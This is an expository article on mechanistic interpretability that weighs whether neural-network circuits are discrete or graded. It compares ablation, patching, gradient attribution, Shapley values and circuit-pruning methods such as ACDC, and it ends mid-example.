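# Are Circuits in Neural Networks Discrete Sets of Components or Graded, Distributed Contributions?

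## What a circuit is, and what discrete and graded mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does by working out how its internal parts compute it. Its best-known kind of explanation is the *circuit*, a small set of parts and the connections between them that researchers think produce one behaviour. They have published circuits for tasks such as picking the right name to finish a sentence, comparing two numbers and continuing a repeated sequence.

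A circuit is usually presented as a list of network parts, so each part is either in the circuit or outside it. The measurements used to make the list are graded. When researchers disable parts one at a time, a few matter a great deal, others matter somewhat, and many matter very slightly. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether the list describes a distinct mechanism inside the network, provides a convenient summary, or imposes a boundary where none exists.

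### Where the idea came from

The idea dates from *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, who studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They claimed that such networks contain *features*, which are patterns of neuron activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head, and that weights connect these features into circuits. A weight is a number, fixed in training, that sets how strongly one neuron's activity affects another's. One of their examples was a family of neurons that detect curves. Each has positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation and negative weights from detectors of opposing orientation. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so a reader can see how the detection works by looking at the weights.

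In this first version, a circuit's edges had numerical weights, but researchers still chose which features to draw. Olah and colleagues acknowledged in passing that the curve detectors also have "a long tail of smaller connections to other features", which they left out because the larger connections seemed most important.

### The transformer as a running sum

Language models use a different architecture, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to divide it into parts.

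A language model reads text as a string of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, or *logit*. A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next. At each position, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, which begins as an encoding of the token there. Each layer adds something to the vector, and a final step after the last layer turns the total into logits. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the *residual stream*.

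Two sorts of component write into the stream. An *attention head* carries information from one position to another: it assigns weights to the tokens so far, reads mostly from those with high weights, and adds the result at the current position. An *MLP block* (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what is there. Standard descriptions bundle all the heads of a layer into one operation, which stacks their results and multiplies the stack by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products, which is why researchers can treat a head as a separate contributor. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each made of 12 heads and one MLP block, the whole computation comes to

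final stream = token encoding + outputs of 144 heads + outputs of 12 MLP blocks

Two things make it hard to treat each head's share of the answer as a fixed quantity that can be read off. The smaller is layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. Elhage and colleagues set it aside, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, justify doing so by treating it as a simple rescaling for any fixed input. The size of the rescaling still differs from one input to the next. The larger problem is that every term in the sum depends on the terms before it. A head in a late layer reads a stream that contains everything the earlier layers wrote, so removing an early head changes what the later heads add. The effects of removing heads therefore need not add up, even though the heads' outputs do.

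This dependence gives the model the shape of a graph. Each *component* (a head, an MLP block, or any other part that researchers can switch off or replace on its own) has a potential connection, or *edge*, to the components after it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with roughly 32,500 edges, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 1.5 million in Llama-3.1-8b. Most researchers now use the word *circuit* to mean a subgraph, which consists of some of the model's components and some of the edges between them.

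### The IOI circuit

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task *indirect object identification* (IOI) and generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

Their main measure of the behaviour was the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here Mary minus John. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model put the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, since other words can also follow. The logit difference leaves out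 those other words and compares only the two names.

To find out whether a component matters, researchers *ablate* it, which means they run the model with that component's output replaced and measure the change in the logit difference. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the component's output on some other input. Wang and colleagues object to zero because it is arbitrary. Later components may depend on a head's typical output, so zeroing the head can do damage unrelated to the information it carries. Wang and colleagues instead used averages over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names. Such an average preserves what those sentences share, such as their grammar, but removes information about which names appeared and whether one was repeated. An ablation result is always relative to the chosen replacement, or baseline, and a different baseline may yield a different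 circuit for the same model and task, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues arrived at 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
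| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred already, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, using the Previous Token heads' record |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the logit difference |
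| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying if someone ablates the Name Movers |

Together, the heads carry out a procedure that a person could follow. They find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

The size of this circuit depends on how one counts. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, but Wang and colleagues give the figure as 1.1% because they count each head only at the token position where it performs its function. They also had to use judgement to decide whether some heads belonged. They labelled three of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads "fuzzy", and one of these puts less than a tenth of its attention on the token that an Induction head is expected to attend to.

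The list contains no MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues left all of them running throughout. In early tests, ablating any single block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of those blocks together left the model unable to do the task.

### Hard circuits and graded circuits

Write *E* for the set of edges in the graph. A *hard circuit* is a function from *E* to {0, 1}: every edge gets a one if it is in and a zero if it is out. A *graded circuit* is a function from *E* to the real numbers, so every edge gets a degree. Sun, who introduced graded circuits under the name "soft circuits", sets the degree of an edge *e* by ablating that edge alone:

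*c*(*e*) = average over the task's inputs of [ *L*(model with *e* ablated) − *L*(intact model) ]

Here *L* is whatever number measures the behaviour, for instance the logit difference. The same two definitions work for components in place of edges.

Applying a threshold turns a graded circuit into a discrete one. Sun notes that many automated methods do this, scoring all the edges and then cutting the list. This step can't be reversed because it discards the sizes and signs of the scores. In the IOI circuit, for example, the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers both count as "in", although they push the logit difference in opposite directions.

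A graded circuit of Sun's kind gives each edge one score, measured with everything else intact. Those scores do not in general determine what happens when several edges are removed at once. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block after the first would score low on such a test, though the model cannot do the task when all of them are removed. So we can't conclude that the graded circuit is complete or that the hard circuit is a degraded copy of it.

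### Boundary, concentration, uniqueness

People who ask whether circuits are discrete may have any of three things in mind, and the literature often runs them together.

The first question is whether contribution has a *natural boundary*, meaning a gap in the ranked component scores such that any sensible threshold would pick the same set. The second is whether contribution is *concentrated*, with a few components holding most of the total. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) measures this by dividing the sum of the absolute scores of the circuit's edges by the sum for all edges. The third is *uniqueness*, whether no other set of components would pass the same tests. Chen and colleagues think that most circuit research has taken uniqueness for granted. They call the assumption that each function has a single privileged mechanism, or nearly so, the Functional Anisotropy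 Hypothesis.

A toy case shows that the answers can differ. Suppose a model has 100 components and a logit difference of 4 on some task, and a circuit is good enough if it keeps a logit difference of at least 3.5 when everything else is ablated. The components could produce the original difference of 4 in several ways.

| Where the 4 comes from | Natural boundary? | Concentrated? | Only one smallest circuit? |
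|---|---|---|---|
| Four components add 1 each, the rest add nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The first component adds 2, the next 1, the next 0.5, halving each time | No | Yes, three hold 87.5% | Yes |
| Eighty components add 0.05 each, twenty add nothing | Yes | No | No, any 70 of the 80 will do |
| Two separate pairs can each produce the full 4, and the output is the larger of the two results | Yes | Yes | No, either pair will do |

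In the halving model, each component matters half as much as the one before, so a short list is a good summary, but no threshold is better justified than the next. The model with 80 equal contributors has a perfectly sharp line between what matters and what doesn't, but an accurate list would have 80 items and explain very little. That model also has more than a trillion smallest circuits, although any two of them share at least 60 components.

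The two-pair model has only two smallest circuits, and they share no components. Grading also does worst on this model. Ablating any one of the circuits' four components doesn't change the output, because the other pair still delivers 4. Every component in the model therefore gets a score of zero, including the four that produce the output.

Evidence from real networks is mixed, but it leans against a boundary between the components in a circuit and the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues found that the importance of the 26 heads in their circuit varied widely, down to about 1% of the original logit difference, and they describe their 2% threshold for including backup heads as arbitrary. A reply in a forum exchange titled *What is a circuit?* also described circuits as generally "not crisp" when a newcomer asked how crisp they are.

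The evidence for concentration is better, at least for some tasks. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how several models distinguish living from non-living things. Ablating only the 20 highest-scoring edges reduced faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that survives, to below 0.1 in every model. Ablating other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage.

However, a small set of components can account for a task without being specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models and found that circuits made of whole components were largely consistent across examples of the same task. But ablating one task's circuit hurt an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit, because the two circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. When the units were single neurons, circuits were specific to their task but inconsistent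 across examples. Whether a circuit is consistent and task-specific therefore depends partly on the choice of units, which is unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that neurons and attention heads often don't correspond to any clean functional role.

### A real part, a simplification or a mistake

Some researchers hold that a well-chosen circuit is a real part of the model. Olah and colleagues argued that claims about circuits can be refuted like claims in natural science, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes this aim in its definition of the field, which requires explanations to be falsifiable and "ontic", meaning composed of real entities.

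Wang and colleagues offer some evidence of the right kind. Their circuit detects which name occurs twice, so they predicted that repeating "Mary" as well would cause more errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without it. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit. The result also supports the mechanism, duplicate detection, more than the exact list of heads, since a circuit of 20 or 35 heads built around the same mechanism would have led to the same prediction.

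On a second view, the cut is a simplification and should be judged by how useful it is. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts ontic explanations with "epistemic" ones, which may use idealisations that match nothing in reality as long as they help someone understand or predict. Barez and colleagues say a circuit can serve as a description of a mechanism, but warn that an analysis may capture one causal pathway and miss others. Bayat Makou and colleagues use "circuit" as an "operational term" for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that the result depends on the method.

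Their experiments fit this view. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small models, and the circuits differed in their edges while performing what appears to be the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Someone who holds the second view can therefore drop the claim that circuits have a natural boundary, and much of the claim that they are unique, and still find them useful. Concentration is harder to drop, because without it no short list would be a good summary. The view's weak point is the phrase "substantial fraction", which sets no limit on how much a summary may leave out.

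Chen and colleagues defend a third view, that the computation is spread through the network and the cut misdescribes it. For the IOI task, they found two subgraphs of GPT-2 small that each perform the task perfectly but share only about 4% of their combined edges. They call the subgraphs that researchers find "causally relevant", but argue that each is one of many and none should be called *the* mechanism.

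Finding two circuits that work is not enough to show that a computation is spread out. In the two-pair toy model, two disjoint circuits each suffice, and 96 of the 100 components do nothing. To tell the cases apart, we can check whether the alternatives run out. Chen and colleagues report that, over 20 subgraphs, the set of edges used by at least one kept growing and the set common to all of them kept shrinking, so the alternatives had not yet run out.

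## Scoring how much each component contributes

The most direct way to score components is to ablate each one in turn, but this takes many runs of the model, so researchers have developed faster methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of each ablation. Different methods can give the same component very different scores, partly because some estimates are inaccurate and partly because the methods don't all measure the same thing.

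### Ablating one component at a time

The basic score, *c*(*n*), used above to define a graded circuit, is the average change in *L*, the measure of the behaviour, when researchers ablate component *n* alone. When *L* is the logit difference, a component that helps the model choose the right name gets a negative score, because ablating it lowers *L*, while a component that works against the right name gets a positive score.

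Li and Janson (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024) compared several replacements on the IOI task in GPT-2 small to see how much the choice matters. They measured damage by how far ablation moved the model's predictions.

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this method (median component) |
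|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Its average output over the task's inputs | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | Its output on another input picked at random | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | Its output on the same sentence with different names | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | 0.907 | 100% |

Li and Janson argue that ablating a component harms a model's performance in two ways. It deletes the information that the component carried about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also feed misleading information to later components, which they call "spoofing". Replacing the component's output with zeros, for instance, may give later components values that usually come from a different input, or values that never occurred in training.

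Optimal ablation, their own proposal, keeps spoofing as low as possible. It replaces the component's output with

*a*\* = the constant *a* that minimises the average loss between the predictions of the model with *n* set to *a* and those of the intact model

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it might take, and the best constant does no more than that. For the median component here, zero ablation does nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute the excess to the use of zeros rather than to lost information.

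The method has drawbacks. Li and Janson find each constant by gradient descent, so every component needs a short training run. Their measure of damage also ignores direction, so a head that makes the right name more likely can get the same score as one that makes it less likely. Finally, the score measures how well the model could do with the best possible constant in the component's place, which is not quite the same as how much the model relies on the component now.

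### Patching between two prompts

*Activation patching* is the usual name for ablation with a matched pair of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt resembles it but calls for a different answer. Researchers run the corrupted prompt and record every component's output. Then they run the clean prompt with one component's output overwritten by the recorded value, and compare *L* with its value on an ordinary clean run:

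*c*(*n*) = *L*(clean run with *n* set to its corrupted output) − *L*(clean run)

They average this over many pairs. Because most of the sentence stays the same, the new value seldom conflicts with what the other components compute. However, someone has to construct the pairs, and Li and Janson point out that no suitable pair may exist for some behaviours.

Even within activation patching on the IOI task, what the score measures also depends on the corrupted prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The score then measures what a component adds compared with having no evidence about which name repeats. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) swaps the two names, so the corrupted prompt favours "John". This compares the component's contribution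 with evidence for the wrong answer, and can move the logit difference roughly twice as far.

Scoring each component takes a separate forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). For GPT-2 small, that is 156 passes per pair of prompts to score the heads and MLP blocks, or 32,491 to score the edges.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

*Attribution patching* avoids the separate runs. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, yields the rate at which *L* changes as each component's output changes slightly. Multiplying that rate by the full difference between the corrupted and clean outputs gives an estimate for every component at once:

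*c*(*n*) ≈ (corrupted output of *n* − clean output of *n*) · (gradient of *L* with respect to the output of *n*, on the clean prompt)

The outputs and the gradient are vectors, and the dot means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The version for edges, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), uses the gradient at the input of the receiving component. Both versions require two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components.

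The estimate is exact if *L* responds linearly to the component, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Jafari and colleagues compared it with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts and found a correlation of only 0.006 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large.

A small example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrates one cause. Take the function

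*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

where ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and is flat from there on. Following *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), let the clean value be 2 and the corrupted value 0. Patching lowers *f* from 1 to 0, so the true score is −1. But the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, and the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. The function has saturated, and a variable that accounts for the entire output appears not to matter. Taking the gradient at the corrupted end doesn't help, since the slope there is 1 and the estimate becomes −2.

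Saturation can affect every component at once. Some researchers measure behaviour by KL divergence, which is how far the patched model's predicted probability distribution is from the intact model's. On the clean prompt, before any patching, the divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero. Hanna and colleagues note that attribution patching therefore can't be used with KL divergence.

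The gradient can overstate an effect too. An attention head multiplies a "query" by a "key" to determine where it attends, and the same earlier component may feed both. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a component's output *X* is 3, the query is 4*X* and the key is 5*X*, so their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting *X* to zero removes 180. The gradient at *X* = 3 is 120, which gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change.

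### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient over the whole line between the corrupted and clean values:

score = (corrupted value − clean value) × (average gradient along the straight line between them)

In the saturated example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, which gives the correct score of −2 × 0.5 = −1. The method also corrects the score in the query-key example, where the average slope is 60 and 60 × 3 = 180. For a network's inputs, the scores add up exactly to the change in the output, a property that *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) calls "completeness".

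Hanna and colleagues applied the idea to circuits in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the token encodings of the two prompts in *m* different proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. They use *m* = 5, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP. An average over five points is still coarse. On the saturated function, evenly spaced points give −0.8 if they include the clean end, as in Hanna and colleagues' formula, and −1.2 if they include the corrupted end, as in the formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

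Inside a network there is a further difficulty. The blended inputs move in a straight line, but a component's output may barely move over one stretch and jump over the next. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total movement, as if the output had moved at a steady rate. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* replaces this with *conductance*, which pairs each gradient with the movement that took place there. Over *K* steps, with *g*ₖ the gradient and *a*ₖ the component's output at step *k*, and both sums running from *k* = 0 to *K* − 1:

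EAP-IG: ((*a*_K − *a*₀) / *K*) × sum of *g*ₖ

Conductance: sum of *g*ₖ × (*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ)

The paper gives an example with two components whose effects add. Patching the first changes the output by 2/3, and patching the second changes it by 1. Most of the first component's change happens over a stretch where the output doesn't respond to it, so integrated gradients overestimate its effect. They score it 10/9 and the second component 1, which reverses their ranking. (The paper prints these scores as 10/3 and 3, which are three times too large, but the order is the same.) Conductance gives 2/3 and 1, the same as patching.

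If every path from input to output passes through a set of edges, the conductance scores of those edges also add up to the total change in the metric. But two edges in sequence can each get full credit for the same effect, so adding up scores over the whole network counts some effects more than once.

In experiments, the circuits that conductance selected were at least as stable across samples of prompts as EAP-IG's, and often more stable. They were not consistently more faithful. According to the paper, this is because patching the excluded edges moves the activations off the path used to compute the scores, which causes an error that a better average along that path can't remove.

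### Relevance patching

*Relevance patching*, or RelP, keeps the formula and the low cost of attribution patching but changes the rules of the backward pass. Jafari and colleagues took the rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing an output among the parts of a network that produced it. The score becomes

*c*(*n*) ≈ (corrupted output of *n* − clean output of *n*) · *ρ*(*n*)

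where *ρ*(*n*) takes the place of the gradient. To compute it, they treat the scale of each layer normalisation and all attention weights as constants. They replace each curved activation function with a straight line from zero through its current value, and where an MLP block multiplies two signals together they halve the result, which avoids the double counting in the query-key example.

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP did better than attribution patching in all eight models tested, though its advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

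The new rules still miss some contributions. For a ReLU, the straight line from zero has the same slope as the function, so RelP gives the saturated example a score of zero, just as the plain gradient does. Treating attention weights as constant is a larger concern for circuits, because no score can then pass back through queries and keys. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads act by changing where the Name Movers attend, and RelP omits that path. Edin and colleagues object to constant attention weights for this general reason, and their own method halves the query-key gradient instead.

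### The Shapley value

All the methods so far score a component with the others intact, or estimate the result of doing so. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, takes account of combinations. Start with every component ablated and restore them one at a time, noting how much *L* rises when component *n* comes back. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

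*φ*(*n*) = (1 / *N*!) × sum over all orders of [ *L*(*n* and everything restored before it) − *L*(everything restored before *n*) ]

Here *N* is the number of components. Suppose two components produce a logit difference of 4 together and nothing separately. Ablating either one removes all 4, so their single-ablation scores sum to 8, although the total logit difference is only 4. Each component is restored after the other in half of the orders, where it adds 4, and before the other in the rest, where it adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 2. In the earlier toy model with two interchangeable pairs, the four working components each scored zero but have a Shapley value of 1.

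Computing the Shapley value exactly is impractical because it requires *L* for every possible set of restored components, and 156 components have about 9 × 10⁴⁶ sets. Researchers can instead sample orders at random, but each order takes about 156 forward passes and the resulting estimate is noisy. Most of the sets also leave the network heavily ablated, in states unlike any that occurred in training, so spoofing is a problem here too. The Shapley value still depends on the choice of replacement.

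The table gives the cost of scoring all the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts.

| Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 158 forward passes |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with 5 steps | 6 forward, 5 backward |
| Conductance with 200 steps, as in the experiments above | 201 forward, 200 backward |
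| Exact Shapley values | 9 × 10⁴⁶ forward passes |

### Contribution to the output and effect of removal

Since the final stream is a sum, researchers can also score a component without removing anything, by measuring how far its output points towards the right answer:

direct contribution of *n* = (output of *n*) · (direction that raises "Mary" relative to "John")

These contributions add up to the logit difference, apart from constant bias terms, if the scale of the last layer normalisation is held fixed. One forward pass is enough to compute them all.

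A component's direct contribution and its ablation effect are different quantities, and either can be large while the other is zero. An S-Inhibition head could write nothing along the Mary-minus-John direction and still be essential, because it influences the heads that do. Conversely, if a component adds the same amount to the logit difference on every prompt, zeroing it would remove that amount, but mean ablation would have no effect because it replaces the component's output with an identical one.

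Something close to this second case occurs in GPT-2 small. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) starts from direct contributions and passes them back through the network to earlier components. Components in the first layer ranked high on IOI prompts, and almost as high on control prompts in which no name repeats. Heads from the published IOI circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the important inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. The first-layer components seem to act like a constant that matters to the output but has little to do with the task. The researchers could detect this only because they had a matched control, which they lacked for another task, comparing years.

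The two quantities are often correlated. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the same researchers scored how strongly components feed later ones, again without ablating anything. Within a layer, those scores had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the harm done by cutting the connections.

### How far the methods disagree

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models, with 1,000 examples per task. The average rank correlation between the two methods' component scores was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

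The circuits built from those scores also differed. The researchers built each circuit from the components that scored in the top tenth on at least half of the examples. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 37% of their components. Two random tenths of a model would have an overlap of only about 0.05. But EAP-IG's circuits for two *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

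For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, 95% of the components in the EAP-IG circuit are MLP blocks, while 81% of those in the RelP circuit are attention heads. Researchers would form very different ideas of how the model does the task depending on which method they used.

The 0.36 may overstate the disagreement somewhat. The study compares EAP-IG scores with the magnitudes of RelP scores, so if the EAP-IG scores kept their signs, a component that both methods rate as strongly harmful would count as a disagreement. The study also computes RelP on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to patching clean outputs into a corrupted run, while EAP-IG averages over the path between the prompts. But better agreement on scores doesn't guarantee similar circuits. In the two Llama models, which had the highest correlations (0.39 to 0.61), the circuits overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45.

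A graded score such as "this head contributes 0.4" has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies the metric, the prompts, the replacement value and the method. Axioms don't remove the need for these choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but that each set fixes the path in advance. A graded circuit keeps the information that a threshold would discard, but its scores still reflect every choice and error made in computing them.

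Mean ablation, optimal ablation and direct contribution measure different things, so they can give the same head different scores without any of them being wrong. Attribution patching, EAP-IG and RelP are all meant to approximate activation patching, so researchers can resolve disagreements between them by running activation patching on some of the components. These should include components with low scores, because a saturated gradient can give an important component a score of zero.

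## Choosing where to cut, and what the cut leaves out

Once every component or edge has a score, a researcher who wants a hard circuit must decide which to keep. The usual options are to cut a ranked list at some point, remove edges one at a time until removals do too much damage, or train a set of on-off switches. Each method depends on a number the researcher chooses, such as a threshold or target size.

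### Cutting a ranked list

The simplest rule is to keep every edge whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. Another is to keep the top *k* edges. Apart from ties, the two rules are equivalent, since every threshold corresponds to some *k*. For example, *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each component, then sets the threshold so that at most *k* components pass.

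Researchers can also choose how much of the behaviour a circuit must keep and let that determine its size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) ranks edges with EAP-IG, then uses a binary search over circuit sizes, from one edge to 5% of the model's edges, to find a circuit that meets a set level of faithfulness. Others score circuits at many sizes instead of choosing one.

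*CIRCUS* (2026) makes the dependence on the threshold visible. It prunes the same graph *B* times with different settings and gives each edge a stability score:

*s*(*e*) = (number of settings under which *e* survives) / *B*

An edge with a score of 1 stays in the circuit at every pruning setting tried, while an edge with a score of 0.3 stays only when the researcher prunes lightly. The score measures how robust an edge's membership is across those settings, not how much the edge contributes.

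### Removing edges one at a time

*Automatic Circuit DisCovery*, or ACDC, doesn't rank the edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed it to automate patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Take a component and one of the edges that feed it.
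2. Ablate that edge by giving it its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.
4. If the increase is less than a threshold *τ*, leave the edge ablated for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to the next component.

One test of ACDC was the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

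ACDC can handle some redundancy that single ablations miss, because earlier removals stay in place as it tests later ones. In the toy model with two interchangeable pairs, every component had a single-ablation score of zero. ACDC would remove one pair without any loss and then keep both members of the other, but which pair it kept would depend on the order of removal. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results. Bayat Makou and colleagues think something similar happened with their 75 circuits, because when the model can do without any one of several edges, a small change in the inputs can change which of them ACDC keeps.

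The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. A hundred removals that each do slightly less than *τ* of damage can together do almost 100*τ*.

ACDC also tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely. When the metric is logit difference, ablating such a component improves the score, so ACDC removes it. In the IOI tests, ACDC never recovered the Negative Name Movers with this metric, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

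### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC has to run the model for every edge, which is impractical for a model like CodeLlama-13B, with 3.88 million edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a *mask* instead. Each edge gets a number *z* between 0 and 1, and the component at its end receives a blend:

input from the edge = *z* × (clean output) + (1 − *z*) × (corrupted output)

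Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together while the model's own weights stay fixed. The loss penalises differences from the intact model's predictions, and a further penalty pushes the number of open edges down towards a target. At the end, masks above a threshold such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. On a version of IOI with 30 templates, the method's circuits were as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, circuits with about 0.04% of the edges matched the full model on a logic task.

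Other methods turn continuous masks into discrete ones differently. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) passes each mask through an S-shaped curve that gets steeper during training until it becomes a step from 0 to 1. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiscoGP, which rounds the masks at 0.5 every time it runs the model but computes gradients as if it hadn't. DiscoGP also trains for completeness, meaning that the rest of the model should do no better than guessing when the circuit is removed.

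After training like this, most masks are likely to sit near 0 or 1. The methods are built to produce this split, so it isn't evidence of a gap in the components' contributions. The size penalty works like a threshold. Roughly, an edge stays open if closing it would increase the prediction error by more than it would reduce the penalty.

ACDC, Edge Pruning and Mondorf and colleagues' method have all recovered the exact circuit in small transformers that researchers compiled from a known program. ACDC did so at any threshold above zero when it used zero ablation. These methods can therefore find a natural boundary in a network built with one, but a model trained on text may not have such a boundary.

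### Why researchers can't simply find the smallest circuit

Looking for the smallest set of components that still produces the behaviour would avoid arbitrary thresholds. Trying every set is as impractical as it is for the Shapley value. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) showed that a fast general method for finding the smallest set almost certainly doesn't exist.

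They studied multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as the components. They asked whether a given network has a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. They proved that this problem is *NP-complete*, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can always solve such a problem in a reasonable time. The problem gets harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. It stays hard in shallow networks, and finding a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest size is also hard.

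A weaker goal that is easy to reach is finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks the circuit. We can find one by deleting neurons until the output changes and then putting the last one back. The rest of the circuit may still include many neurons that do nothing. They argue that ACDC is suited to finding such circuits, which would help explain why its circuits can contain superfluous parts and vary with the settings.

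These are worst-case results, and they depend on interactions between neurons. If contributions add up, the smallest circuit is easy to find by sorting the components by contribution and taking them from the top until the total is large enough. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They also count a circuit as correct only if its output matches exactly, and leave open whether allowing approximate outputs would help.

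### Five heads and two hundred small components

Even when contributions add up, it may be unclear where to cut. Suppose 5 heads contribute 1.2 each to a model's logit difference of 10, and 200 other components contribute 0.02 each. The heads contribute 6 in total and the small components contribute 4.

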